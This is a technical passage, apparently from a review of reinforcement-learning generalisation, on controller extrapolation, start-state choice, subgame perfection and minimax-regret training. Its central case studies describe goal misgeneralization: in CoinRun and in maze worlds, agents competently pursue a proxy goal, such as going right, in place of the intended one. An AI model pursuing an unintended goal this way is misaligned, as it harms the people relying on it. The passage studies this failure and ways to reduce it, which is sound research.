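Training starts with K = 0 and builds every update to K from states the system visited during training. K therefore never applies control in a direction at right angles to all of those states, however long training lasts. In some systems, this rules out extrapolation entirely. For example, if A and B are identity matrices, the state never leaves the span of the starting states used in training. A start of length 1 at right angles to that span then stays where it is for all H steps, with an excess cost of H.

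**A system that cycles through every direction.** Suppose A turns the first direction into the second, the second into the third, and so on, and the last back into the first. All training episodes start in the first direction. Under the untrained controller the state passes through all D directions, so the first update contains information about each of them. With a suitable step size, and H a multiple of D, this one update already minimises the training cost. For both measures, the remaining error satisfies

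error ≤ 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² of the baseline

When D is 5, this limit is 0.64 for H = 5, about 0.10 for H = 20 and about 0.006 for H = 100.

After the update, the error differs between directions. A start in direction k is at distance 2(k − 1)/(H + D) from zero after one step, compared with 1 under the baseline. With D = 5 and H = 20, the distances are 0, 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32. Directions that the system enters later in the episode have larger errors because they contribute less to the update. Further training cannot reduce these errors, because the new controller sends the training start straight to zero and never visits the other directions again. As with the robot at Ledge, everything the controller learned about them came from its early, unskilled episodes.

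**Random systems.** If the entries of A are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the untrained system almost surely passes through every direction, given enough steps. Razin and colleagues prove that one update then reduces the expected optimality measure by a fraction of at least ηH(H − 1)/D, where η is the step size. However, the proof requires η to be so small that, with D = 5 and H = 5, the guaranteed reduction is less than two parts in 100 billion. The result shows that some extrapolation occurs, but not that it is enough to be useful.

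Policy gradient reaches a larger and better controller than the baseline that doesn't extrapolate. One might expect it to select the baseline, because in ordinary linear regression with many perfect solutions, gradient descent from zero picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The baseline is the smallest solution to the control problem, since the training starts fix what K does in their own directions and control in any other direction adds to its norm. Policy gradient gets a different result because in control, unlike in regression, the current solution affects which data come next. Adding a small penalty on the size of K, a common practice with other models, would push the controller towards doing nothing in unfamiliar directions.

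In experiments with D = 5 and H = 5, repeated with 20 random seeds, Razin and colleagues found no extrapolation in the system that stays put and substantial but imperfect extrapolation in the cycling and random systems. The random systems did far better than the theorem guarantees, though often worse than the cycling system, which the theory does not explain.

The researchers also trained neural networks to hold a simulated pendulum upright and to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target position. An untrained network applies almost no control, so both systems fall early in training and pass through lower positions. The trained networks handled new starts below the training starts almost perfectly. By changing the training objective, they also produced networks that did well from the training starts but badly from the new ones. For the quadcopter, how well the network handled a new start varied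 with that start's distance from the training starts.

Razin and colleagues note that the theorem for random systems covers only the first update, the optimality measure and normally distributed matrices, and that the step size it allows shrinks faster than exponentially as H grows. The theory as a whole also assumes linear systems and exact gradients, while most reinforcement learning estimates gradients from sampled episodes.

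### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

A controller that applies no control in an unfamiliar state is incompetent there. An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but behave as if it were maximising a reward its designer did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization. The written reward is correct and the agent scores badly on it, so this differs from a mistake in the reward.

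Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level for each episode. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it was at a random place that the agent could reach. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

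No action can move the coin before the agent collects it, so every test level with the coin elsewhere was unreachable from the training starts. "Go to the coin" and "go right" produced the same behaviour in training, so they had the same J.

The learned goal could be described in other ways, such as "go to the wall". The researchers tested this description by letting the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it carried on to the right. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had therefore generalised differently, so a developer cannot rely on the critic to predict what the policy will do.

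Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure formally by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for some goal, or that it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position was goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For an agent that got stuck after its own starting position changed, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

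Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Whether it is more dangerous depends on the environment. At Ledge, a robot that drives off by accident gets the same reward of −100 as one that drives off to reach something below.

### What later experiments added

A success rate alone can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. An agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50%. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

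Small changes to the training levels can have a large effect. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could handle coins anywhere in a level after training on levels where the coins were spread over only the rightmost 20%.

The share of training levels an agent needs that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one varies between tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid worlds with different shares of these levels. With ordinary training, agents needed about 1% in one world and about 10% in the other two. Training for longer helped slightly in the 1% world.

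Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return in at most a share ε of levels, some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere is within ε of the highest average return. This is because the policy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest. Training that only approximately maximizes average return may therefore produce such a policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. They propose training instead on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return.

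Together, these experiments support the view that generalisation, not the reward, determines what an agent does in states it never visits during training. The simplest argument is that training uses only the rewards it samples. If a robot never enters Ledge during training, changing the reward for "drive on" there from −100 to 8 doesn't change any update, so the same random seed produces exactly the same policy.

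The reward still influences behaviour in these states indirectly, because it shapes the behaviour that the network generalises from. A few visits to these states during training can also be enough to change what the policy does there. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that the network can represent easily, or that give it more frequent feedback than the intended goal does. When agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line in one of their mazes, they chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

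### Predicting which goal an agent learns

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict such choices from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, where the training objective does not constrain which one the agent chooses. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

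The choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Scores given to each object for each agent correctly predicted, for about 90% of new pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem, so neither preference is a general rule. Goals from the first stage of training still influenced agents after the second.

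In their model of these results, each feature, such as "red" or "cross", has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on an object raises those weights until the object's value reaches a fixed target. The weights rise more for features that the network learns more easily.

Suppose the target is 1 and the network learns all features equally easily. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of ½ each, so a blue cross has a value of ½ although the agent never trained on one. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the ring already has a value of ½ from its colour, so training adds only ¼ to the weight of each of its features. This leaves "red" at ¾, "cross" at ½ and "ring" at ¼. Under this model, the agent will usually choose a blue cross over a blue ring, even though its latest training rewarded only rings.

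The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains relatively little of the variation overall. The experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm and one run per training sequence, so the fitted weights may not carry over to other agents, especially where a goal is not a simple sum of visible features.

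## Choosing the starting states used in training

So far, the start distribution μ has been given as part of the problem, but in training the developer chooses it. A developer who expects every real episode to begin at Dock can still start some training episodes at Ledge. This doesn't change V* or the uniformly optimal policies, because neither depends on μ, but it changes which gaps lower the training score and therefore which ones optimisation acts to reduce.

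### From training starts to the starts met in use

Let μ be the start distribution in training and ρ the one in use. The loss in use is the average gap under ρ. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(s), then replacing every ratio with the largest one, gives

Σₛ ρ(s) [V*(s) − V(s)] ≤ maxₛ ρ(s)/μ(s) × Σₛ μ(s) [V*(s) − V(s)]

The loss in use is at most the training loss times the largest ratio of a state's start probability in use to its start probability in training. This holds because the gap between a state's optimal value and its value under the policy is never negative.

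Suppose 1% of training episodes start at Ledge and the rest at Dock, but in use half start at each. The ratio of a state's starting probability in use to that in training is 0.5/0.01 = 50 at Ledge and about 0.5 at Dock. A policy with a training loss of 0.1 can therefore lose up to 50 × 0.1 = 5 per episode on average in use. A policy that is optimal from Dock but drives on at Ledge about 9.5% of the time loses this much, because its gap at Ledge is 10 and half the episodes start there.

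| Share of training starts at Ledge | Largest ratio if half the starts in use are at Ledge | Largest ratio if all starts in use are at Dock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Raising the share of training starts at Ledge from 1% to 10% makes the guarantee there ten times tighter and barely weakens the one for Dock. If the developer knows nothing about ρ, the ratio ρ(s)/μ(s) could be as large as one divided by the smallest μ(s). Giving every state equal probability minimises this bound, but with a million states it is still a million.

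The bound assumes that rewards and transitions stay the same. It doesn't cover a robot whose reverse gear has failed, because the fault changes V*.

### Why training from the natural starts can stall

Kakade and Langford changed the starting states for another reason, to get a higher return from the natural starting states. In their example of 50 states in a row, training from the natural starting state stalls because a random policy almost never reaches the goal. Reweighting data from another policy that does reach the goal doesn't solve this, because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

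The Dock robot can get stuck for a related reason. If its policy moves to Ledge and backs off, for a return of 4.5, it never visits Corridor. If the policy would choose "stop" at Corridor, the robot therefore doesn't learn that "go" is better there. If 10% of training episodes start at Corridor, the robot discovers the reward of 10. Moving to Corridor then becomes the better choice from Dock, so training from Dock improves as well.

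Kakade and Langford call the distribution of starting states used in training a restart distribution. Using one requires being able to place the agent in states drawn from it. This is a weaker requirement than knowing all the transition probabilities, but a robot that must learn from one unbroken run of experience cannot meet it.

Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, uses the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the current policy's usual behaviour in that state. It repeats four steps:

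1. Find a second policy that usually chooses actions with large advantages.
2. Run episodes from the restart distribution to estimate the second policy's average advantage over the states that the current policy visits.
3. Stop if this average is small.
4. Otherwise, replace the current policy with a mixture that follows the second policy with a small probability α at each step.

The algorithm uses a small α because the second policy may be worse in some states, so switching to it completely could lower the return. With high probability, every update raises the average return under μ. If values are scaled by 1 − γ and R is the largest reward, the algorithm stops within 72R²/ε² rounds regardless of the number of states, where ε is the accuracy of step 1. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1, it stops after at most 7,200 rounds.

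The quality of the final policy does depend on μ. Suppose no policy has an average advantage of ε or more over the states that the current policy visits when it starts from μ. Then

J* − J ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × maxₛ d*(s)/μ(s)

where J is the return from the starts in use and d* is the visitation distribution of an optimal policy from those starts. The loss is small if little improvement remains and μ gives enough weight to the states that an optimal policy visits. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up losses over an episode. The other arises because starting in s with probability μ(s) only guarantees that the policy spends a share (1 − γ)μ(s) of its time there. When γ is 0.99 the two factors multiply to 10,000, so the bound is often too loose to use as a number.

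For the stuck robot with 10% of starts at Corridor and the rest at Dock, the largest average advantage is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The largest ratio, leaving out the time after the episode ends, is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. The bound on the loss is therefore 0.1/0.01 × 0.9 = 9, and the true loss is 4.5. If every start is at Dock, the average advantage is zero, so the robot appears to have finished learning when it earns only half the possible return, but the ratio at Corridor is infinite.

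Starting episodes at states along an optimal route does not improve behaviour in states off that route. For example, starting some episodes at Dock and the rest at Corridor is enough to learn the best route from Dock, but the reckless policy is still μ-optimal. A developer who wants good behaviour at Ledge has to include starting states that lead there, even though no optimal policy goes there from Dock.

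### Can a developer check that the starts are broad enough?

Bhandari and Russo assume that μ covers every region where an optimal policy spends time. If the set of policies also meets certain conditions, policy-gradient training with exact gradients cannot get stuck at a policy with less than the highest J.

Stachurski and colleagues object that this assumption is hard to check, but Bhandari and Russo note that in a finite process it is enough for μ to give every state some probability. A developer can check that without knowing an optimal policy. But the probabilities may be tiny, so in a large problem this condition seldom gives a useful guarantee. If μ is uniform over a million states and an optimal policy spends a tenth of its time in one of them, the ratio in Kakade and Langford's bound is at least 100,000.

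Training from a broad range of starting states can also fail when the policy cannot set each state's action separately. In an example from Bhandari and Russo, an agent moves between a left and a right state. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and switching sides costs 2. The policy has one parameter, the probability of choosing "right", which is the same in both states. When γ is above ½, always choosing "right" is optimal. But if training begins with a low probability of "right", raising it slightly increases the total cost, because the agent incurs the cost of switching and then usually switches back. Gradient training therefore settles on "always left". Working out the gradient shows that this happens for every start distribution μ.

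### An experiment that measured every state

Most experiments report only the return from the usual starts. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, also measured how far the learned policy's values were from the optimal values across all states, using the square root of the sum of squared differences. Their environment was a grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 placed ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 placed seventeen steps away. On a third of moves, the agent went in a direction it had not chosen.

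One experiment ran the learning algorithm Sarsa(λ) 100 times under each of several conditions. One condition added a reward for rarely tried actions. Another restarted the agent in states it had already visited, choosing each with probability inversely proportional to its number of visits. A third chose starting states uniformly at random from all states.

Restarts improved the policy over a larger part of the grid than training from the usual start, and did about as well as uniform starts. This is encouraging for developers who cannot list every state, because the restarts used only states the agent had found. But none of the methods came close to the optimal values. Jordan and colleagues suspect this was partly because they never reduced the size of the learning steps, but they did not test that explanation. The grid was also small and every state in it could be reached, so the result may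 not carry over to large problems.

A further test compared agents with and without restarts when both received a bonus for rarely tried actions. The agents with restarts spent more time in the room farthest from the start, at both bonus sizes and every level of randomness tested.

### Exploring first, then training

In many environments, the agent cannot be placed in a chosen state. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) varies the starting states without doing this. At the beginning of each training episode, a separate exploration policy acts for a random number of steps, up to a limit K, and ignores the task's rewards. The agent then takes over and learns only from what follows. Every new starting state is reachable from the original ones, but the researchers wanted to know whether training from these states would also help in test states that cannot be reached from the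 original ones.

In a small example, an agent must reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of four training tasks starts it at the end of a different arm, with a different background colour, and extra moves connect the ends of neighbouring arms. An agent that always takes the best path needs only one action for each colour, so it can learn to act on the colour alone. Explore-Go first makes up to eight random moves, so the agent sees each colour in several positions and the colour no longer predicts the best action. Over 100 runs, ordinary PPO solved the training tasks but often failed when the background colour was new. Explore-Go learned more slowly but did much better with the new colour.

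The results on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, were much weaker. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. Over five runs per game, Explore-Go was perhaps better in three games and perhaps worse in two, with no clear difference in the other 11. In the three games where it was perhaps better, objects move by themselves, so even an agent that hardly moves encounters varied states. The researchers suspect that their exploration policy did not find interesting enough starting states in the other games.

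In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go on 200 training layouts of the four-room grid and 200 unreachable layouts with new doorway positions. Over 20 runs, it improved test performance with both PPO and DQN, an algorithm that learns action values, but lowered training performance with PPO. It also helped in a first-person maze with four goal positions in training and 14 in the test. On two simulated control tasks, its advantage was slight and possibly due to chance.

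Visiting more states was not enough by itself. A version of DQN that explored throughout training tried a larger share of the possible actions than Explore-Go, but it did worse on the test layouts and its estimates of V* were less accurate, averaged over all reachable states. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that this is because an exploring agent often leaves a state without learning how much reward good behaviour from there would bring, whereas Explore-Go lets the agent try to solve the task from that state. They acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this cause.

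### When exploring starts are still not enough

Monte Carlo learning estimates action values from the returns of complete episodes and always follows the action with the highest estimate. The usual safeguard is exploring starts, which gives every combination of a state and a first action a positive probability of beginning an episode. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) reports experiments in which the method settled on a suboptimal policy even though each of these probabilities stayed above a fixed minimum. In these experiments, only the estimate for the first action of each episode was updated. The failure can occur when the action with the highest current estimate gets far fewer updates than the others.

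Unequal updates can make the learner switch to a worse action. Suppose action A is worth 8 but is estimated at 4, and action B is worth 6 but is estimated at 3. If A's estimate moves a tenth of the way to its true value and B's moves halfway, the estimates become 4.4 and 4.5, and the learner switches to B. If both move halfway, they become 6 and 4.5, and the learner keeps A.

Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that the method reaches the optimal values if all first actions are equally likely within each state and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. Some states can still begin episodes far more often than others. Earlier proofs for general processes required equal updates for every state-action pair. In chess, choosing evenly among the legal moves in one position is easy, but equal updates would mean sampling evenly from about 10⁴⁵ positions.

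They also point out that a developer can undo the benefit of exploring starts by phasing them out too quickly. If the probability of a particular start is 1/4 in the first episode, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, that start has a 50% chance of never occurring.

### Four ways to choose the starts

*Natural starts* require only a description of how episodes begin in use. They add no overhead and use no network capacity on situations that will never arise. They are a good choice when the starts and transitions are known and unlikely to change, but they leave other states poorly covered and can stall learning.

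*Random early actions* require no resets. One random move from Dock puts the robot on Ledge half the time. The agent does not learn from the random steps. With K at 50, as for DQN in the four-room grid, they take up about 25 steps per episode, out of at most 100. Random actions cannot lead to Stairwell, which no policy can reach, and they rarely get far along Kakade and Langford's row of states. They waste capacity if they mostly produce states that no real fault or operator would cause. Witty and colleagues also use random actions to create test states, so a developer who trains this way needs another kind of test as well.

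*States taken from other agents or people* can be used only if the recordings are detailed enough to restore the full state, including velocities, and the simulator can load them. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go, which can come from recordings of a skilled operator. For a robot that will take over from people mid-task, recordings of ordinary operators are more useful, because they include the awkward positions in which people hand over. The recordings take time to collect and cover only the states those operators reached. Training from these states wastes capacity if no such handover will occur, or if the people were playing for fun instead of attempting the task.

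*Uniform resets* need a simulator that can place the agent in any state and a way to draw valid states. For example, drawing evenly from all positions and velocities in Mountain Car would include combinations that can never occur. Uniform resets are the safest choice when nothing is known about future starting states, but each state in a large problem gets very little training. An adversary instead looks for levels where the policy does badly and concentrates training on them.

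Training on starting states that never occur in use does the most harm when the network cannot treat states separately. Suppose states x and y look identical to the network. "Left" earns 1 at x, "right" earns 2 at y, and the other action earns nothing in either state. If training starts in x and y equally often, "always right" averages 1 and "always left" averages 0.5, so training produces "always right". If only x occurs in use, that policy earns nothing, whereas training only on x would have produced "always left", which earns 1 every time.

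Mixing natural starts with the broader ones, as Kakade and Langford propose, limits this risk. If a share β of training episodes begins from the natural starts, the transfer bound limits the loss from those starts to 1/β times the training loss, or twice the training loss when half the episodes are natural. In the example with x and y, using one natural start for every uniform one would mean that 75% of episodes start in x, and "always left" would win 0.75 to 0.5.

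## Demanding good behaviour in every state or in the worst case

A policy trained on an average over starting states can behave badly in a rare state and lose very little of its score, however the developer chooses those starting states. The developer can instead use a stricter criterion, either requiring the best possible value in every state or judging a policy by its largest shortfall from that value in any state. Game theorists developed the first criterion in the 1960s and 1970s, because strategies in games can have the same flaw as μ-optimal policies.

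### A threat that costs nothing

Suppose a shop is the only one in a town, and a rival is deciding whether to open there. If the rival opens, the shop can accommodate it or start a price war.

| What happens | Rival earns | Shop earns |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the shop accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| The rival enters and the shop fights | −1 | −1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. "Enter" and "accommodate" form one equilibrium. "Stay out" and "fight" form another, because the rival would lose 1 by entering, and while the rival stays out, the shop earns 2 whether it plans to fight or accommodate. The encyclopedia entry *Subgame Perfection* describes the second equilibrium as resting on an incredible threat. If the rival did enter, the shop would do better to accommodate it.

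The plan to fight has the same flaw as the reckless policy at Ledge. As long as the rival stays out, both of the shop's plans earn 2, so both are μ-optimal. But the plan to fight has a gap of 2 in the state after entry.

Reinhard Selten ruled out such threats in 1965 by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the game that starts at a single position known to the players and contains everything that can follow from it. The shop's decision after entry is a subgame in which accommodating is the better choice, so "enter" and "accommodate" is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

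van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, states the condition for games in which players see every earlier move. At no decision point can a player gain by deviating, provided that nobody else deviates afterwards. With only one player, this means that V(s) = V*(s) in every state, which is why Grand-Clément compares subgame perfection with uniform optimality.

### Removing the threat with small mistakes

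Subgame perfection doesn't rule out every threat that isn't credible. Suppose the rival can open a large branch or a small one, and the shop must respond before it knows which. Fighting is worse for the shop in both cases. But the shop's decision doesn't start a subgame, because it doesn't begin at a single known position. The only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium in which the rival stays out and the shop threatens to fight counts as subgame perfect. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, subgame perfection is "still too permissive" for most games with hidden information because such games have few subgames.

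*Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) introduced a stricter concept, now known as trembling-hand perfection. At each decision, a player has a small probability of making a mistake, independently of other mistakes, and a mistake can produce any available action. The players choose their best strategies given these mistakes. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of such strategies as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero.

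In the original game, suppose the rival intends to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The shop's expected earnings are:

- if it accommodates: 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε
- if it fights: 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε

Accommodating is better by 2ε, however small ε is. The shop therefore plans to accommodate, and a rival that expects this will enter. The threat disappears for the same reason when the shop can't see the size of the branch.

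Small mistakes have the same effect in the shop example as slips have in the Dock robot example. They give the state after entry some weight, so the best plan must also be good in that state.

Mistakes have the same limits in training. If they are very rare, their effect may not show up in a training run. They also never lead to a state that no action can reach, such as Stairwell.

The kind of mistake can matter too. If fighting were the better response to a small branch and the worse response to a large one, the shop's best plan would depend on which branch the rival was more likely to open by mistake. Van Damme notes that an equilibrium counts as perfect if at least one pattern of mistakes, with probabilities shrinking to zero, justifies it, even if other patterns would not.

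### When a bad plan raises the return

The shop earns 1 in the subgame perfect equilibrium and 2 when the rival believes the threat. If the shop could sign a binding contract to fight, and the rival could read it, the rival would stay out. The shop's return from the start would then be 1 higher, although it would have a gap of 2 in a state it doesn't visit.

The theorem that a finite, discounted process has a uniformly optimal policy doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The rival's move also depends on what the shop would do in a state that may never occur. When other agents can read or predict a policy, the actions it prescribes in unvisited states can therefore affect J.

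Committing to fight hurts a shop if its rival enters anyway. Suppose the rival does the opposite of what it intends with probability ε. A shop committed to fighting expects 2 − 3ε, while a shop that accommodates expects 1 + ε, because its rival sometimes stays out by mistake. Committing is better only if ε is below ¼.

A reputation can sometimes replace a contract. In a 1978 paper, Selten considered a chain store that faces a different potential rival in each of a finite series of towns, where every rival knows what happened in the earlier ones. The store has no reason to fight in the last town, so fighting in the town before it deters nobody, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town. Yet van Damme says intuition suggests that the store would fight early to keep later rivals out. Later models allow a tiny probability that the store prefers to fight. In these models, a store without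 that preference acts as if it had one while many towns remain, and rivals stay out.

Subgame perfection also assumes that players expect rational behaviour from an opponent who has just acted irrationally. According to the MIT slides, this makes sense if unexpected moves are mistakes, but less sense if the opponent made them deliberately.

None of this is a reason to prefer the reckless robot, because nothing at Dock responds to what the robot would do at Ledge. Before demanding the best action in every state, a developer whose agent will bargain or compete with others should check whether those others can predict its policy. If they can, the demand may lower the agent's return.

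### Minimising the largest regret

For large problems, a developer can rarely compute V* in every state. A more practical criterion compares policies by their regret on each level, which is the shortfall from the best return possible there. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest of these shortfalls as small as possible:

minimise over policies π: max over levels θ of [best return on θ − return of π on θ]

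Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the minimax regret objective to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage. A level that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a weight of only 0.001 in an average, but under minimax regret it counts in full if its regret is the largest.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the objective against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy for the intended goal. For example, the intended goal might be for a mouse to find the cheese in a maze, and the proxy to reach the top left corner, where the cheese nearly always is. They call a level distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy loses more than an amount C of the true return there. In all other levels of their model, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.

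A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can be within ε of the best average return in training if at most a share ε of training levels are distinguishing. But if a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, the policy falls more than βC short of the best average return there. With ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, it could be within 0.01 of the best in training and more than 0.5 below the best in deployment.

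A policy within ε of minimax regret cannot fail this way. The proof is short:

1. The policy can observe the level, so a single policy can act optimally on all of them. The smallest possible value of the largest regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.
3. Its average regret is then at most ε for any mixture of those levels, including the mixture it meets in use.

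With ε = 0.01, this rules out the policy that loses more than 0.5. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return for every mixture of levels is also within ε of minimax regret.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The policy can tell which level it is in.
- The set of levels includes those in which the two goals conflict, and the developer can train on them once they turn up. The developer doesn't need to know the proxy in advance.
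- The reward is correct in those levels, although they are rare cases that a designer may not have checked.
- Training gets close to the smallest possible maximum. If the program that chooses the training levels only comes within η of the largest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

A policy with zero regret on every level can still act badly in states that it doesn't visit. If every level starts the robot at Dock, the reckless policy has zero regret. Adding one level that starts at Ledge raises the policy's largest regret to 105.

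Choosing the policy with the highest return on its worst level fails if some level is impossible. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns 0, so every policy has the same worst return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents to maximise their worst-case return. In the mazes with cheese near the corner, the program choosing levels filled about 80% of its collection with unsolvable ones in most runs, compared with about 18% among ordinary training levels. The agents failed even on ordinary mazes. Minimising worst-case regret avoids this problem because every policy achieves the best possible return in an impossible maze, and so has no regret there.

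### Training against an adversary in three grid worlds

The experiments used mazes of 13 by 13 squares, in which each square had roughly a one in four chance of being a wall.

| World | Usual training levels | Test levels | Behaviour under the proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | goes to the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | goes to the dish |
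| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | collects more keys than it needs |

The researchers mixed levels like those in the test into training, at shares from one in 100,000 to one in ten, as well as zero and 100%. Ordinary training drew levels directly from this mixture. The regret-based methods added an adversary, a program that keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. One method, robust prioritized level replay, can only collect levels that the mixture has produced. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the levels it has collected. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a rare distinguishing level but could not turn a usual level into one.

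Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return on a level, which is usually unknown. The practical estimate used the highest return any version of the agent had achieved on that level so far. For comparison, an exact method calculated the best return with a graph algorithm written for each world.

In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of the training levels to resemble the test levels. Every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

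In the dish world, ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps still produced less robust policies at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. However, in the two cheese worlds, the regret-based runs took about 80 minutes instead of 40 for the same number of training steps, because the adversary also has to evaluate levels.

To confirm that the failures were goal misgeneralization, the researchers checked that the failing agents still did well on the usual levels and pursued the proxy on the test levels. In the dish world, they had made the proxy easier to learn by giving the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares, so the advantage of regret-based training in that world depends partly on how strongly the observations favour the proxy.

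Regret-based training still failed in several cases:

- *The adversary never found the right levels.* Each method had a share below which it failed, except ACCEL with exact regret, which failed only at zero. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese freely, or change the numbers of keys and chests, succeeded even at zero.
- *The estimate of regret was too low.* In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the test-like levels, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by chance. If the best possible return is 3 but the agent has never earned more than 1 and still earns 1, the estimated regret is 0 and the true regret is 2. The adversary then leaves out the levels that the agent most needs.
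- *Some positions remained weak.* When the researchers moved the cheese around a fixed maze, some agents still missed it in particular squares.

The theorem describes an ideal adversary, but these failures show that the results depend heavily on the actual one. A developer can test the adversary by building a few levels with a known flaw and checking whether it collects them.

### When one level hides all the others

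The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't tell levels apart. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1.

If the agent goes left with probability p, its regret is 2 − 2p in the first maze and 2p in the second. The larger of the two is smallest when p = ½, where both equal 1.

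Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so the regret there is at most 0.9. A policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and stands still in every ordinary maze therefore has a maximum regret of 1.0, the same as a policy that tosses the coin and solves every ordinary maze. Both are minimax-regret policies.

Training makes the problem worse. An ideal adversary chooses each T-maze half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze, because the T-mazes have the largest regret, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

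Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for such cases with a weaker bound. They add to ε the difference between the smallest achievable maximum regret and the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve on the levels in use. If only ordinary mazes occur in use and one policy can solve them all, the added term is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. No policy can lose more than 0.9 in those mazes, so every policy satisfies the bound.

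### Refining minimax regret step by step

Beukman and colleagues propose to keep the minimax guarantee and then improve the policy wherever the guarantee leaves it free:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the levels that the adversary chooses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when it plays those levels.
3. Remove those levels. Minimise the largest regret on the remaining ones, changing only behaviour that is not yet fixed.
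4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has chosen every level.

In the example, the first round commits the policy to the coin toss in the T-mazes. The second round covers the ordinary mazes, where the largest regret can fall from 0.9 to 0.

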